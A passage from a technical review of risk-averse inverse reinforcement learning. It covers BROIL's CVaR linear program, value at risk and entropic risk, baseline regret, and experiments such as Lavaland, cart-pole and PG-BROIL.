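The same arithmetic describes a restricted worst-case adversary, which can shift probability towards reward functions under which the policy does badly but cannot pick one outright. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, it can lower the probability of any reward function by at most half and raise it by at most a factor of 10.5. A reward function that the demonstrations almost rule out therefore has little effect on the objective unless the policy does extremely badly under it. This answers the main objection to LPAL, that its adversary could choose a reward function that contradicted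 the demonstrations.

The result still depends on the posterior's tail. At α = 0.95, the switching point would fall from 0.79 to 0.20 if the −500 outcome had a probability of 1% instead of 5%, with the other 4% going to the +50 outcome. It would rise only to 0.84 if the probability were 10%, with the increase taken from the +50 outcome. Underestimating the probability of a rare disaster therefore changes the robot's behaviour much more than overestimating it does, at least when the disaster already fills the tail. For harms that the demonstrator avoided, the tail comes mainly from the designer's prior.

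### Why not value at risk?

Brown and colleagues reject value at risk as an alternative to CVaR for three reasons, even though a statement like "a return of at least −100 with 95% confidence" is easy to explain.

The first is computational. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) shows that optimising a policy's value at risk is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Maximising value at risk means choosing which 5% of the reward functions to ignore, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of functions. Some special cases are easier. If the rewards are normally distributed, for instance, value at risk is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which standard methods can optimise for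 α above one half. A posterior made of samples doesn't simplify in this way.

Value at risk also ignores how bad the outcomes beyond its cut-off are, so a small change in α can reverse the decision. At α = 0.95, the value at risk of crossing the patch is −40, so the robot crosses. At α = 0.96, it drops to −500, so the robot takes the detour. A designer could not easily justify choosing one of these values of α over the other.

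Their third reason is that value at risk is not a "coherent" risk measure. Among other things, a coherent measure never penalises an agent for spreading its risk. This matters because BROIL's policies spread risk.

### From the objective to a linear program

A large problem has too many policies to score one at a time, so Brown and colleagues turned the search into a linear program. Its main unknowns, like LPAL's, are the discounted action counts x(s, a), called occupancy frequencies.

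Occupancy frequencies are useful because they make returns linear. If the posterior consists of N sampled reward functions R₁, …, R_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, the policy's expected return under the i-th of them is

ρ_i = Σ R_i(s, a) x(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The action probabilities themselves would not do, because changing what the robot does in one state also changes how often it reaches the others, so returns are not linear in them.

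The frequencies must also describe possible behaviour, since a robot cannot spend all its time beside the dock without first getting there. LPAL ensures that they do with linear constraints on visits and arrivals, known as flow constraints.

The expected-value term is Σ p_i ρ_i, which needs no further work. CVaR is harder, because which reward functions belong to the tail depends on the policy, and the policy is what the program is looking for. The general formula for CVaR, which comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's work on financial risk, avoids the problem. In the program's notation it is

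CVaR_α = the maximum over σ of σ − Σ p_i max(0, σ − ρ_i) / (1 − α).

Raising σ by 1 adds 1 to the first term. It also adds 1 to the shortfall of every return below σ, which lowers the expression by the total probability of those returns divided by 1 − α. Raising σ from a very low value therefore increases the expression until a share 1 − α of the probability lies below σ, where the tail ends. At that point, subtracting the average shortfall within the tail from σ gives the tail's average return.

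The formula defines CVaR as a maximum over σ, and the agent also maximises over policies, so a single program can do both by treating σ as one more unknown. This would not work if CVaR were a minimum over σ.

One non-linear piece remains, the max(0, σ − ρ_i). Brown and colleagues replace it with a new unknown z_i that must be at least σ − ρ_i and at least zero. Because a larger z_i lowers the objective, the solver makes it as small as the constraints allow, which is exactly max(0, σ − ρ_i) wherever the shortfall counts. The complete program is to maximise

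λ Σ p_i ρ_i + (1 − λ) × (σ − Σ p_i z_i / (1 − α)),

subject to

ρ_i = Σ R_i(s, a) x(s, a) for every sampled reward function i,

z_i ≥ σ − ρ_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every i,

LPAL's flow constraint for every state s,

x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The standard-form programs in the paper's appendix have a sign error that affects anyone implementing the method from them. They put a plus in front of the z term, where the formula in the main text correctly has a minus. With a plus, larger shortfalls would improve the objective, and the programs would have no finite solution.

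The last step, as in LPAL, turns the occupancy frequencies back into a policy by dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state. If a state is never visited, this ratio is undefined, and any action will do as long as the model of the environment is right.

Brown and colleagues solved the program for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on average, using a standard solver on a laptop. They compare this with about two hours for an earlier method that optimised CVaR on a similar grid with a known reward function. The comparison is loose because the two methods address different risks. The earlier one dealt with bad luck during a run, and the distribution of a run's total reward is not linear in the occupancy frequencies. The two-minute figure also excludes the computationally intensive posterior sampling that comes first.

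The number of samples limits how much of the tail the program can represent. With 2,000 equally likely samples, CVaR averages the worst 100 at α = 0.95 and the worst 20 at α = 0.99. With only 20 samples, CVaR at α = 0.95 would be the single lowest value. A rare disaster may not appear in the samples at all, and the agent cannot hedge against a reward function that was never sampled. If a reward function has a posterior probability of one in a thousand, 2,000 independent samples have about a 14% chance of missing it.

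### When it helps to randomise

The program searches over both randomised and deterministic policies, so its solution may cross the patch sometimes and take the detour at other times. Whether randomising helps depends on how many of the options are uncertain.

Suppose the robot crosses with probability q and otherwise takes the detour, which certainly costs 100. If the patch is worth b, its expected return is qb − 100(1 − q). A lower b always means a lower expected return, so the same values of b make up the tail whatever q is. The CVaR of the mixture is therefore

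q × CVaR(b) − 100(1 − q).

The mean is also linear in q, and so is the whole soft-robust objective. The score therefore changes linearly from the detour's at q = 0 to the crossing's at q = 1, and one of these two endpoints is always optimal. Any mixture scores worse than the better endpoint, except at the value of λ where the preferred route switches and all mixtures tie.

Now suppose that the detour has no fixed cost but crosses a second patch, with the same distribution as the first and independent of it. Each route on its own has a mean of +5 and a CVaR of −500 at α = 0.95. If the robot tosses a coin, its expected return under each reward function is the average of the two patches' values. That average is −500 only if both patches are ruinous, which has a probability of 0.25%. The worst 5% of the distribution consists of:

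| Average of the two patches | −500 | −270 | −250 | −230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within the tail | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0225 |

The CVaR of the coin toss is −255.5, about half as bad as either route alone, and the mean is still +5, so the robot prefers the coin toss at every λ below 1. Value at risk is −40 for either route alone and −230 for the coin toss, so a robot maximising it would choose a single route rather than spread its risk. Brown and colleagues object to this incoherence.

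Randomising helps only if the robot makes the trip many times. On a single trip, it has a 5% chance of crossing a ruinous patch whether it picks a route or tosses a coin. The coin toss looks safer because BROIL averages over chance events, including the coin toss, before it measures the spread across reward functions. If the robot makes the trip daily, the hedge works as the calculation suggests. The probability that at least one of its routes is ruinous rises from 5% to 9.75%, but a single ruinous patch then does only half as much damage. A lower CVaR of this kind offers no protection against a harm that is ruinous even if it happens only once, such as running somebody over.

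A designer might therefore prefer a deterministic policy, which would also be easier to test but can be harder to compute. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) studied a robust planning model called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", in which only a limited number of states can depart from their expected rewards or transition probabilities. Earlier work had shown how to compute the best randomised policy efficiently when only the rewards are uncertain, but Wu and colleagues found that computing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only a single terminal reward may depart from its expected value. Their model differs from BROIL's, but CVaR over a finite list of reward functions is also a worst case when α is close enough to 1, so a deterministic version of BROIL would probably face the same difficulty.

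### Absolute return or baseline regret

So far, performance has meant the policy's own expected return. Brown and colleagues also propose making a different quantity robust, which they call baseline regret:

ψ(π, R) = (the return of π under R) − (the demonstrator's return under R).

Despite its name, this measures how much a policy outperforms the demonstrator, so higher is better. Regan and Boutilier's regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable one, so lower is better.

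Switching to baseline regret does not change how a risk-neutral agent ranks policies, because it subtracts the same constant, the demonstrator's average return over the posterior, from every policy's score. It can change the ranking only through the CVaR term, because the reward functions that give a policy its lowest returns may not be the ones under which it does worse than the demonstrator.

Suppose the vacuuming robot's owner demonstrated the task in a room without a rug, with three moves over tile, which gives discounted counts of 2.71 for tile and 0 for rug. In the new room, the robot can again take three moves over tile, or it can take one over the rug. It considers two reward functions equally likely. One gives −4 for each move over tile and −5 for each move over rug, and the other gives −1 for tile and −6 for rug.

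| | Tile −4, rug −5 | Tile −1, rug −6 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from going round | −10.84 | −2.71 | −6.78 | −10.84 |
| Return from crossing | −5 | −6 | −5.5 | −6 |
| Lead from going round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead from crossing | 5.84 | −3.29 | 1.28 | −3.29 |

For any α of at least 0.5, CVaR here is the worse of the two figures. If the robot maximises only the CVaR of its return, crossing is better than going round, because a long trip over tile could carry a large penalty. It can do slightly better by crossing with probability 0.89, which raises its worst expected return from −6 to −5.64. If it maximises only the CVaR of its lead, it goes round. The owner also drove over three tiles, so the tile penalty cancels out and the only risk left is the rug. This robot keeps going round until λ rises above 0.72.

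Javed and colleagues show why this happens in general. With linear rewards, the lead over the demonstrator is

Σ w_j × (μ_j(π) − μ_E,j),

where w_j is the weight of feature j and the bracket is the difference in how often the two policies meet it. Uncertainty about w_j has no effect if the policy and the demonstrator meet the feature equally often. It creates risk when the policy visits something that the demonstrator never did, or skips something good that the demonstrator visited. Baseline regret therefore makes an agent cautious about unfamiliar things in particular, whereas absolute return makes it cautious about anything that might be costly.

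The agent can still improve on the demonstrator. Where the posterior is confident that a feature is bad, the agent gains by encountering it less often than the demonstrator did, and this gain remains in the tail. Where the weights are uncertain, the agent follows the demonstrator's behaviour. LPAL with free signs could only match the demonstrator. BROIL with baseline regret, λ = 0 and α close to 1 plays the same game as LPAL, except that the adversary has to choose among reward functions sampled from the posterior.

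Brown and colleagues cite reinforcement learning results suggesting that a regret objective is more appropriate when a good baseline policy is available. Without demonstrations, absolute return is the only option, and they use it for a machine-maintenance problem that has only a prior. Baseline regret has two drawbacks. It treats the demonstrator's habits as free of risk, including bad habits that are not clearly bad under the posterior. Like LPAL, it also relies on an estimate of the demonstrator's feature counts, and errors in that estimate can distort the tail term.

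### Soft robustness and entropic risk

The idea of softening a worst-case guarantee is older than BROIL. In *A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity*, Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown (2010) studied how to seek a high expected payoff without knowing the true probability distribution. Standard robust optimisation gives the same guarantee for every distribution in a plausible set. Their framework lets the level of protection vary smoothly across the set, and they connect it to the theory of convex risk measures, which include CVaR. Daniel Brown and colleagues, who developed BROIL, cite this work by David Brown and his coauthors as a precedent and say that nobody had studied the approach in inverse reinforcement learning.

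The main alternative to CVaR within this family is entropic risk. For an uncertain return X it is

−(1/κ) × log E[exp(−κX)],

where κ is a positive number that sets the aversion to risk. The exponential gives low returns a disproportionate weight. As κ approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean, and as κ grows it approaches the worst case. On the patch, it behaves like this:

| κ | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
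|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk of crossing | −3 | −98 | −210 | −470 |

A robot that maximised entropic risk alone would cross for κ below about 0.0061 and take the detour above it. Varying κ covers the whole range between the mean and the worst case, as varying α does for CVaR. Unlike CVaR, entropic risk has no sharp cutoff for the tail. Its adversary can shift probability by any amount but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the shift, while CVaR's adversary can shift probability without penalty up to a fixed limit.

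Because of that smoothness, randomising between two routes can score better than taking either one. With κ = 0.01, crossing scores −210 and the safe detour −100, but tossing a coin between them scores about −86. Halving the robot's exposure to the patch cuts the risk penalty by more than half, so mixing can help even when only one of the routes is uncertain.

A more serious drawback for imitation learning is that entropic risk depends on the units of reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, including the penalty for the detour, and κ stays at 0.001, crossing scores about −2,100 and the detour scores −1,000. The robot now takes the detour, although it crossed before the change. The mean and CVaR both scale by exactly ten, so BROIL's choice stays the same. Demonstrations do not determine the scale of the rewards, so a designer who uses entropic risk must choose κ and the scale together.

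Entropic risk has practical advantages. Brown and colleagues note that replacing CVaR with it would turn their linear program into another tractable convex problem. Entropic risk is also differentiable everywhere, while CVaR has kinks where a reward function enters or leaves the tail, which matters for policies trained by gradient methods. Javed and colleagues tried both measures and found broadly similar behaviour. But in the navigation task with the grey patch, at λ = 0 and λ = 0.2, the robot trained on entropic risk cut through the patch's edge, while the robot trained on CVaR avoided the patch entirely.

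## Experiments in small worlds that can be solved exactly

In a small enough world, a linear program can find the exact best policy for any λ and α. Any odd behaviour must then come from the objective or the posterior, because no training is involved. Brown and colleagues tested BROIL in two such worlds, one where the agent had only a prior over costs and one where it had a single demonstration.

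### When to repair a machine

A factory machine passes through four states as it ages. In each state, the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Parts are expensive, but neglect may damage the machine, and the agent does not know how much the damage would cost. Brown and colleagues gave the replacement cost a normal distribution. They gave the cost of doing nothing a gamma distribution with a low average and a long tail of high costs, which grew longer as the machine aged. The discount factor was 0.95, and the machine was equally likely to start in any state. They drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior, set α to 0.99 and used absolute return.

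With λ = 1, the agent never repairs the machine, because not repairing it is cheaper on average. As λ falls, the agent starts to repair some of the time. With λ = 0, it repairs with some probability in states 2 and 3 and always repairs in state 4, when the machine is oldest.

A single decision with invented numbers shows why the agent mixes its actions. Suppose doing nothing costs 10 on average, with an exponential distribution (a simple kind of gamma distribution), and replacing parts costs 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A risk-neutral agent does nothing. But in the worst 1% of cases, doing nothing costs 56 on average and replacement only 38, so an agent that considers only those cases prefers replacement. It can do slightly better by doing nothing one time in ten, which lowers its average cost in the worst 1% of cases to about 36. If the two costs are independent, doing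 nothing still costs 10 on average when parts are unusually expensive, so occasionally doing nothing hedges against expensive parts. Like the coin toss between two uncertain patches, this hedge is useful only to an agent that faces the same decision many times.

Brown and colleagues report that BROIL became much more robust here by sacrificing a small amount of expected return. Part of this result follows from the objective alone. At any λ, BROIL's policy scores at least as well on the soft-robust objective as the risk-neutral policy does. Rearranging that inequality gives

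gain in CVaR ≥ λ / (1 − λ) × loss in expected return.

At λ = 0.9, in any problem, the agent gives up expected return only if CVaR rises by at least nine units for each unit lost. At λ = 0.5, CVaR must rise by at least one unit, and at λ = 0 there is no minimum. The experiment shows how much CVaR the agent could gain in one example, but that amount depends on the costs that Brown and colleagues assumed.

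It also depends on very few samples, because the tail contains only 20 of the 2,000 reward functions. With that many samples, the estimated CVaR of doing nothing in the invented example would typically be off by about 3. A policy optimised on 20 samples will also tend to look better on them than on a new set.

### Two cautious policies on the same grid

The other world is a grid of white and red cells, with an exit in the bottom-right corner. The agent does not know the reward for either colour. It sees one demonstration, which stays on white cells and ends at the exit. The demonstration does not cover the top-right part of the grid, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior, with β = 10, and set α to 0.95.

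| What the agent makes robust | λ | Route from the top right |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute return | 0 | Cuts through a red cell at the far right |
| Baseline regret | 0 | Avoids red completely |
| Either | 1 | Takes the shortcut through red |

With λ = 0, both agents optimise only for the worst 5% of their posterior, but the absolute-return agent crosses red and the baseline-regret agent avoids it. Asking for full caution therefore doesn't determine how an agent will behave. Brown and colleagues explain that the absolute-return agent balances the risk of red against the likelihood that white is costly too. For the baseline-regret agent, the cost of white largely cancels out, as the tile penalty did for the vacuuming robot. As λ rises, this agent becomes more willing to take the shortcut.

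Rescaling the reward functions probably contributes to this result. Every sampled weight vector has length one, so with two colours the only unknown is the angle θ. The reward is −cos θ for a white cell and −sin θ for a red one. If the demonstration shows that both rewards are negative and that red is at least as bad as white, θ lies between 45° and 90°. The reward is then between −0.71 and 0 for a white cell and between −1 and −0.71 for a red one.

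Suppose the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, while the detour crosses five white cells, as the demonstrator did. These routes are illustrative. Ignoring discounting and treating every angle in the range as equally likely, the returns are:

| | White −0.71, red −0.71 | White 0, red −1 | Average over all angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2.12 | −1 | −1.65 |
| Detour | −3.54 | 0 | −1.86 |
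| Shortcut's lead over the demonstrator | 1.41 | −1 | 0.22 |

The worst return is −2.12 for the shortcut and −3.54 for the detour, so an agent that maximises its worst return takes the shortcut. The shortcut could return 1 less than the demonstrator gets, while the detour always ties, so an agent that maximises its worst lead over the demonstrator takes the detour. The risk-neutral agent takes the shortcut. Brown and colleagues found the same three choices.

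In this example, the rescaling limits the penalty for red to at most 1. If the posterior also contained an unscaled reward function with red at −20, the worst return from the shortcut would fall below −20 and both cautious agents would go round. Because the absolute-return agent crosses red in a world where red cannot be a disaster, the grid doesn't show that such an agent would also drive over an unfamiliar object in the road.

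The absolute-return policy also differs from the demonstration in one cell that the demonstration covers. At β = 10, the posterior allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. A larger β makes the policy match every demonstrated action. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL's policies may not always fit people's intuitions about safe behaviour.

### What the comparison with rival methods shows

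Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL, a worst-case method, and maximum-entropy IRL, a risk-neutral one. Maximum-entropy IRL looks for behaviour that matches the demonstrator's feature counts and is otherwise as random as possible. LPAL and maximum-entropy IRL both produced erratic policies. The LPAL agent avoided red but did not always leave quickly. The maximum-entropy agent sometimes cut through red and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL with baseline regret beat both on expected return and CVaR over the posterior.

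BROIL could not have lost this comparison, because Brown and colleagues scored every policy on the posterior samples, using the quantities that BROIL maximises. They did this to avoid committing to one true reward function. No policy can score above BROIL's frontier on those samples, so only the size of the gap was in doubt. A harder test would draw a true reward function, generate a demonstration from it and score each policy under that function. Ideally, the demonstrator would make different mistakes from those the Boltzmann model predicts. Brown and colleagues have published their code, which would make such a test easier to run.

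The gap may also have little to do with attitudes to risk, because both rivals try to match feature counts, which alone can make an agent wander. Suppose the demonstrator crossed eight white cells, for a discounted count of 6.73, and the agent starts only three cells from the exit. Leaving directly gives the agent a count of 2.85, which is 3.88 below the demonstrator's. To match it, the agent would have to linger on white cells, even though every plausible reward function penalises this.

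LPAL had this problem because Brown and colleagues ran it without the signs of the features, in the form that can only match the demonstrator. With the signs, which mark both colours as costs, its objective would not have favoured loitering, though it would not have done much to favour a quick route either. The demonstrator never touched red, so the best LPAL could guarantee is a tie, which it can achieve by any route that avoids red and crosses no more white than the demonstrator did. LPAL with signs would have been a fairer comparison, though perhaps still a weak one.

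Maximum-entropy IRL is a poor stand-in for risk neutrality because it adds randomness on purpose. BROIL with λ = 1 is a cleaner example, which uses the same posterior and goes straight through red to the exit. The difference between BROIL at λ = 1 and BROIL at lower values of λ is a fair measure of the harm from risk neutrality on this grid, and it is much less dramatic than maximum-entropy IRL's wandering.

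### Lava that the designer forgot

Brown and colleagues' example of excessive caution, a robot that won't touch red flooring in case it is lava, refers to an earlier experiment. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied a designer who writes down a reward function after considering only some of the situations the robot will meet. Their robot treats the written function, called the proxy, as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that a designer with true weights w would choose a given proxy with probability proportional to

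exp(β w · φ),

where φ is the feature counts that the robot would obtain by following that proxy in the training world. If that world contains no lava, the lava entry in φ is zero, and every possible lava weight explains the proxy equally well. The robot's posterior for lava is then the same as its prior.

Inferring the designer's true reward from a proxy is closely related to learning from demonstrations. Computing the exact posterior is intractable because it requires a sum over every proxy the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One estimates the sum from a sample of proxies. The other solves the training world with the proxy, treats the result as β demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.

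Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the robot in a grid called Lavaland and measured the share of runs in which it touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot had a feature for each terrain. In the harder ones, it saw only 50 numbers per cell and had no built-in lava detector. A robot that combined the posterior with worst-case planning touched lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. The advantage held when the proxy was a linear function of the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking some lava cell for the target.

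The amount of caution depended on details of the planning method. The robot could look for the worst sampled reward function over a whole route, or separately at every step. Suppose one sample scores unfamiliar terrain A at −3 and B at +3, and another sample reverses them. A route over one cell of each totals 0 under either sample, because the errors cancel. If the robot instead takes the worst sample at each step, both cells score −3 and the total is −6. The step-by-step version assumes an owner whose objective changes along the way, but it avoided lava far more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this was because their posterior had few samples. The whole-route version can give every terrain its worst value only if a single sample contains all of those values. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on this work, still lists both versions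 as options.

The robot also needed something to compare its reward with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- the reward of the starting cell, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain,
- the average feature counts from training, which make it try to repeat what it did there,
- a measure of how much reward was available across all possible routes.

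The training counts worked best, perhaps because the test maps usually offered a route much like those in training. These counts resemble the demonstrator's feature counts used in baseline regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose among these planning methods by first comparing them on the simpler versions of Lavaland, so the results on those versions may look somewhat too good. The harder versions were not used for this choice and gave a more independent test.

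These results are good evidence that a robot can recognise terrain its designer never considered, but weaker evidence for worst-case planning. The experiment counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. It also compared a literal robot with one that was both uncertain and risk-averse, but included no robot that maximised expected return over the same posterior. Such a robot might well have crossed the lava, since possible good and bad values would tend to cancel in the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expected that asking the designer questions would solve this problem.

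### Worst cases that fit the demonstrations

The adversary in LPAL can choose a reward function that contradicts the demonstrations. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, removed that freedom. Their adversary may choose only weights w under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal:

w · μ_E ≥ w · μ − ε for every set of feature counts μ that some policy can achieve.

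The agent then maximises its worst absolute return over this set, without using probabilities.

Huang and colleagues use an example with two routes and two candidate reward functions to show how their method differs from LPAL. The demonstrator takes the top route, which returns 100 under one function and 70 under the other. The bottom route returns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both functions are admissible, because the demonstrator falls short of the best route by at most 20. An agent that must never do worse than the demonstrator stays on the top route, since the bottom one could return 10 less. Huang and colleagues' agent takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. In this example, the comparison with the demonstrator keeps an agent on the riskier route. BROIL with baseline regret would also stay on the top route at low λ. If the two functions were equally likely, it would switch to the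 bottom route only when λ exceeded two-thirds.

Huang and colleagues' main test resembled Lavaland. A demonstrator crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain, scoring between −0.1 and −0.5 a cell, to reach a goal worth 10. The agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid in which 20% of the cells had a terrain absent from the demonstration. Over 100 runs, the worst-case agent never entered the new terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the demonstrator. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the agent kept further away from the new terrain but occasionally slipped into it. The comparison agent knew the true scores of the four familiar terrains and drew a random score between −1 and 0 for the new one. It crossed the new terrain much more often.

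The worst-case agent's success follows almost directly from its definition. No policy in the demonstration grid could reach the fifth terrain, so the inequality does not limit that terrain's weight, and the adversary can make it as bad as the overall limits allow. The comparison agent was also weaker than a risk-neutral one would have been. An agent that averaged over scores between −1 and 0 would have valued the fifth terrain at −0.5, the same as the worst familiar terrain, and would usually have gone round it too.

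Caution reduced performance only slightly in this world as well. If the terrain is random and a fifth of it is new, the chance that new terrain blocks all four sides of an interior cell is 0.16%, so there is nearly always a way round. Huang and colleagues also kept only maps on which the agent could reach the goal under every admissible reward function. That would exclude maps where worst-case planning left the agent stuck, which is the failure critics of such planning worry about.

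Their other experiment better shows how much reward caution can lose. A cart balances a pole and earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives. Huang and colleagues marked two stretches of track, one with a blue block and one with a yellow block. One demonstrator practised with only the blue block, which subtracted 2 per step, and learned to stay to the right of it. Another practised with only the yellow block, which added 2 per step, and earned over 1,000 per episode.

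An agent that learned only from the blue-block demonstrator knew nothing about yellow, so it kept to a narrow strip between the blocks, where it would earn about 500 over 500 steps. If yellow was worth as much as before, the agent was giving up at least half of what it could have earned. When Huang and colleagues added the yellow-block demonstrator and kept the same worst-case objective, the agent ranged further right, over the yellow block. The second demonstrator removed much of the excess caution because the adversary could no longer treat yellow as a serious hazard.

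### How far a worst-case bound overstates the danger

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) tested whether an agent can tell how badly it might be doing, whereas the Lavaland and terrain experiments measure whether an agent avoids something unfamiliar. They checked the agent's answers against known reward functions. They measured a policy's loss the way Regan and Boutilier measure regret, so high values are bad.

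Their worst-case bound is the largest gap between the policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's, which is the quantity that LPAL minimises when it does not know the signs. Their probabilistic bound uses the posterior instead:

1. Sample reward functions by Bayesian IRL.
2. Compute the policy's loss under each one and sort the losses from smallest to largest.
3. Pick a loss high enough up the list to exceed the value at risk with 95% confidence.

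With their settings, the sampler keeps 495 reward functions. A bound on the value at risk at α = 0.95 is then the 478th-smallest loss. The plain 95% point would be around the 470th, and the extra eight places allow for sampling error.

Brown and Niekum generated 200 random 9-by-9 grids, each with eight kinds of terrain and a known reward function. In one test, they compared their own bounds for policies learned by an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng with a theoretical guarantee that Syed and Schapire had proved without using a prior.

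| Average size of bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of bounds that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Value at risk, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Guarantee without a prior | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The theoretical guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that the probabilistic bound achieves with one. Its guarantee that the loss is below 47.53 is uninformative, because no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. The absolute values of the weights add up to one, so two cells can differ in reward by at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 then limits the total loss to 10. By the same formula, the guarantee would drop below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations.

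The worst-case bound from feature counts is a more serious competitor. It always held in the grids with perfect demonstrations, but the probabilistic bounds were often four times tighter across a range of policies. The difference mattered most in a simulated driving task. Brown and Niekum gave the agent one demonstration of safe driving, 100 steps long, in which the car changed lanes at random without hitting anything. They then used both bounds to rank three ready-made policies, with these average results over 20 repetitions:

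| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Value-at-risk bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last, below the one that hits cars on purpose. The safe car spends most of its time in the right lane and the demonstrator did not, so its largest gap in feature counts is in lane use. Collisions are rarer and produce smaller gaps. An adversary that ignores the demonstration can choose a reward function that penalises the right lane most. The posterior gives such a reward function low probability, because the demonstrator drove in the right lane without any reluctance, and the probabilistic bound ranks the three policies correctly. This result counts against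 an unrestricted adversary, but not against Huang and colleagues' version, which would also have to be consistent with the demonstration.

The accuracy of the probabilistic bound depends on the model behind it. In the grid experiments, Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the same range that their uniform prior covered, so the prior was about right. They also tested a mistaken model of the demonstrator. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, bounds that used a confidence parameter (β in the Boltzmann model) of 50 often underestimated the true loss, because the agent treated random actions as evidence of preferences. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds that were still tighter than the worst-case one. A designer who trusts the demonstrator too much can therefore get an agent that underestimates its loss, and cannot detect the error from the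 bound alone.

Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy on a small grid of red and white cells, similar to the one later used for BROIL. A single demonstration showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. The most likely reward function made red only slightly worse, and the policy based on it crossed red cells from a new starting point. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time, each time choosing the change that most reduced the value at risk at α = 0.99. The final policy avoided red. This search can miss a better policy because it stops when no single change gives an improvement.

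*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to decide what to ask the demonstrator. The robot chooses queries to reduce the value at risk of its policy's loss, so it asks about uncertainty that could hurt its performance. Such an agent would have reason to ask about the yellow block before deciding to avoid it.

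## Experiments with trained control policies

Brown and colleagues' linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. A robot arm meets neither requirement, because its joints can take any angle and its designer rarely knows exactly how it will respond to each motor command. Designers usually train policies for such robots by trial and error. Training may not find the best policy, so a poor result can now come from either the objective or the training.

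### How PG-BROIL trains a policy

Javed and colleagues adapted BROIL to this setting as policy-gradient BROIL (PG-BROIL). A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than usual more likely and the others less likely. It judges an action by its advantage, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average from the same state. PG-BROIL has N sampled reward functions, so every action has N advantages, and the method needs a rule for combining them.

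Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rollouts, meaning the sequences of states and actions that it produces.
2. Score every rollout under each of the N reward functions, and average the scores to estimate the policy's return v_i under each function.
3. Find the σ that maximises the CVaR formula. The formula is linear in σ between neighbouring returns, so it is enough to try the N values v_1, …, v_N.
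4. Update the policy, giving each action the weight

Σ P(R_i) × A_i × (λ + (1 − λ) × T_i / (1 − α)).

Here A_i is the action's advantage under reward function R_i, and T_i is 1 if v_i is at or below σ and 0 otherwise. The rule gives extra weight to the reward functions under which the policy currently does badly.

With 20 equally likely reward functions, α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, the function with the lowest return gets a weight of 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2 / 0.05) = 0.24, and each of the others gets 0.04. If an action has an advantage of 1 under each of the other 19 functions and −5 under the lowest-return one, its weighted average advantage is 0.76 − 1.2 = −0.44, so the update makes the action less likely. A risk-neutral update would use the plain average, 0.7, and make it more likely.

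Scoring the same rollouts N times takes more computation but no extra robot time, which is usually scarcer. Using baseline regret changes only which reward functions count as the tail. Javed and colleagues derived the baseline-regret version but used absolute return in their experiments.

The paper's printed rule handles ties badly. CVaR is an average, so the tail weights should add up to one, but the rule gives full weight to every reward function at or below σ, even one that belongs only partly to the tail. In the navigation task with the grey patch, the value −500 has a probability of 0.05 and α is 0.96, so its tail weight is 0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25. If the robot stays off the patch, its returns under all five patch values are equal, so all five count as tail and the weights add up to 25. An implementation should scale the weights so that they add up to one.

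### Tests with a given prior

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL on three tasks in which they supplied the distribution over reward functions, so that errors in inferring rewards could not affect the results.

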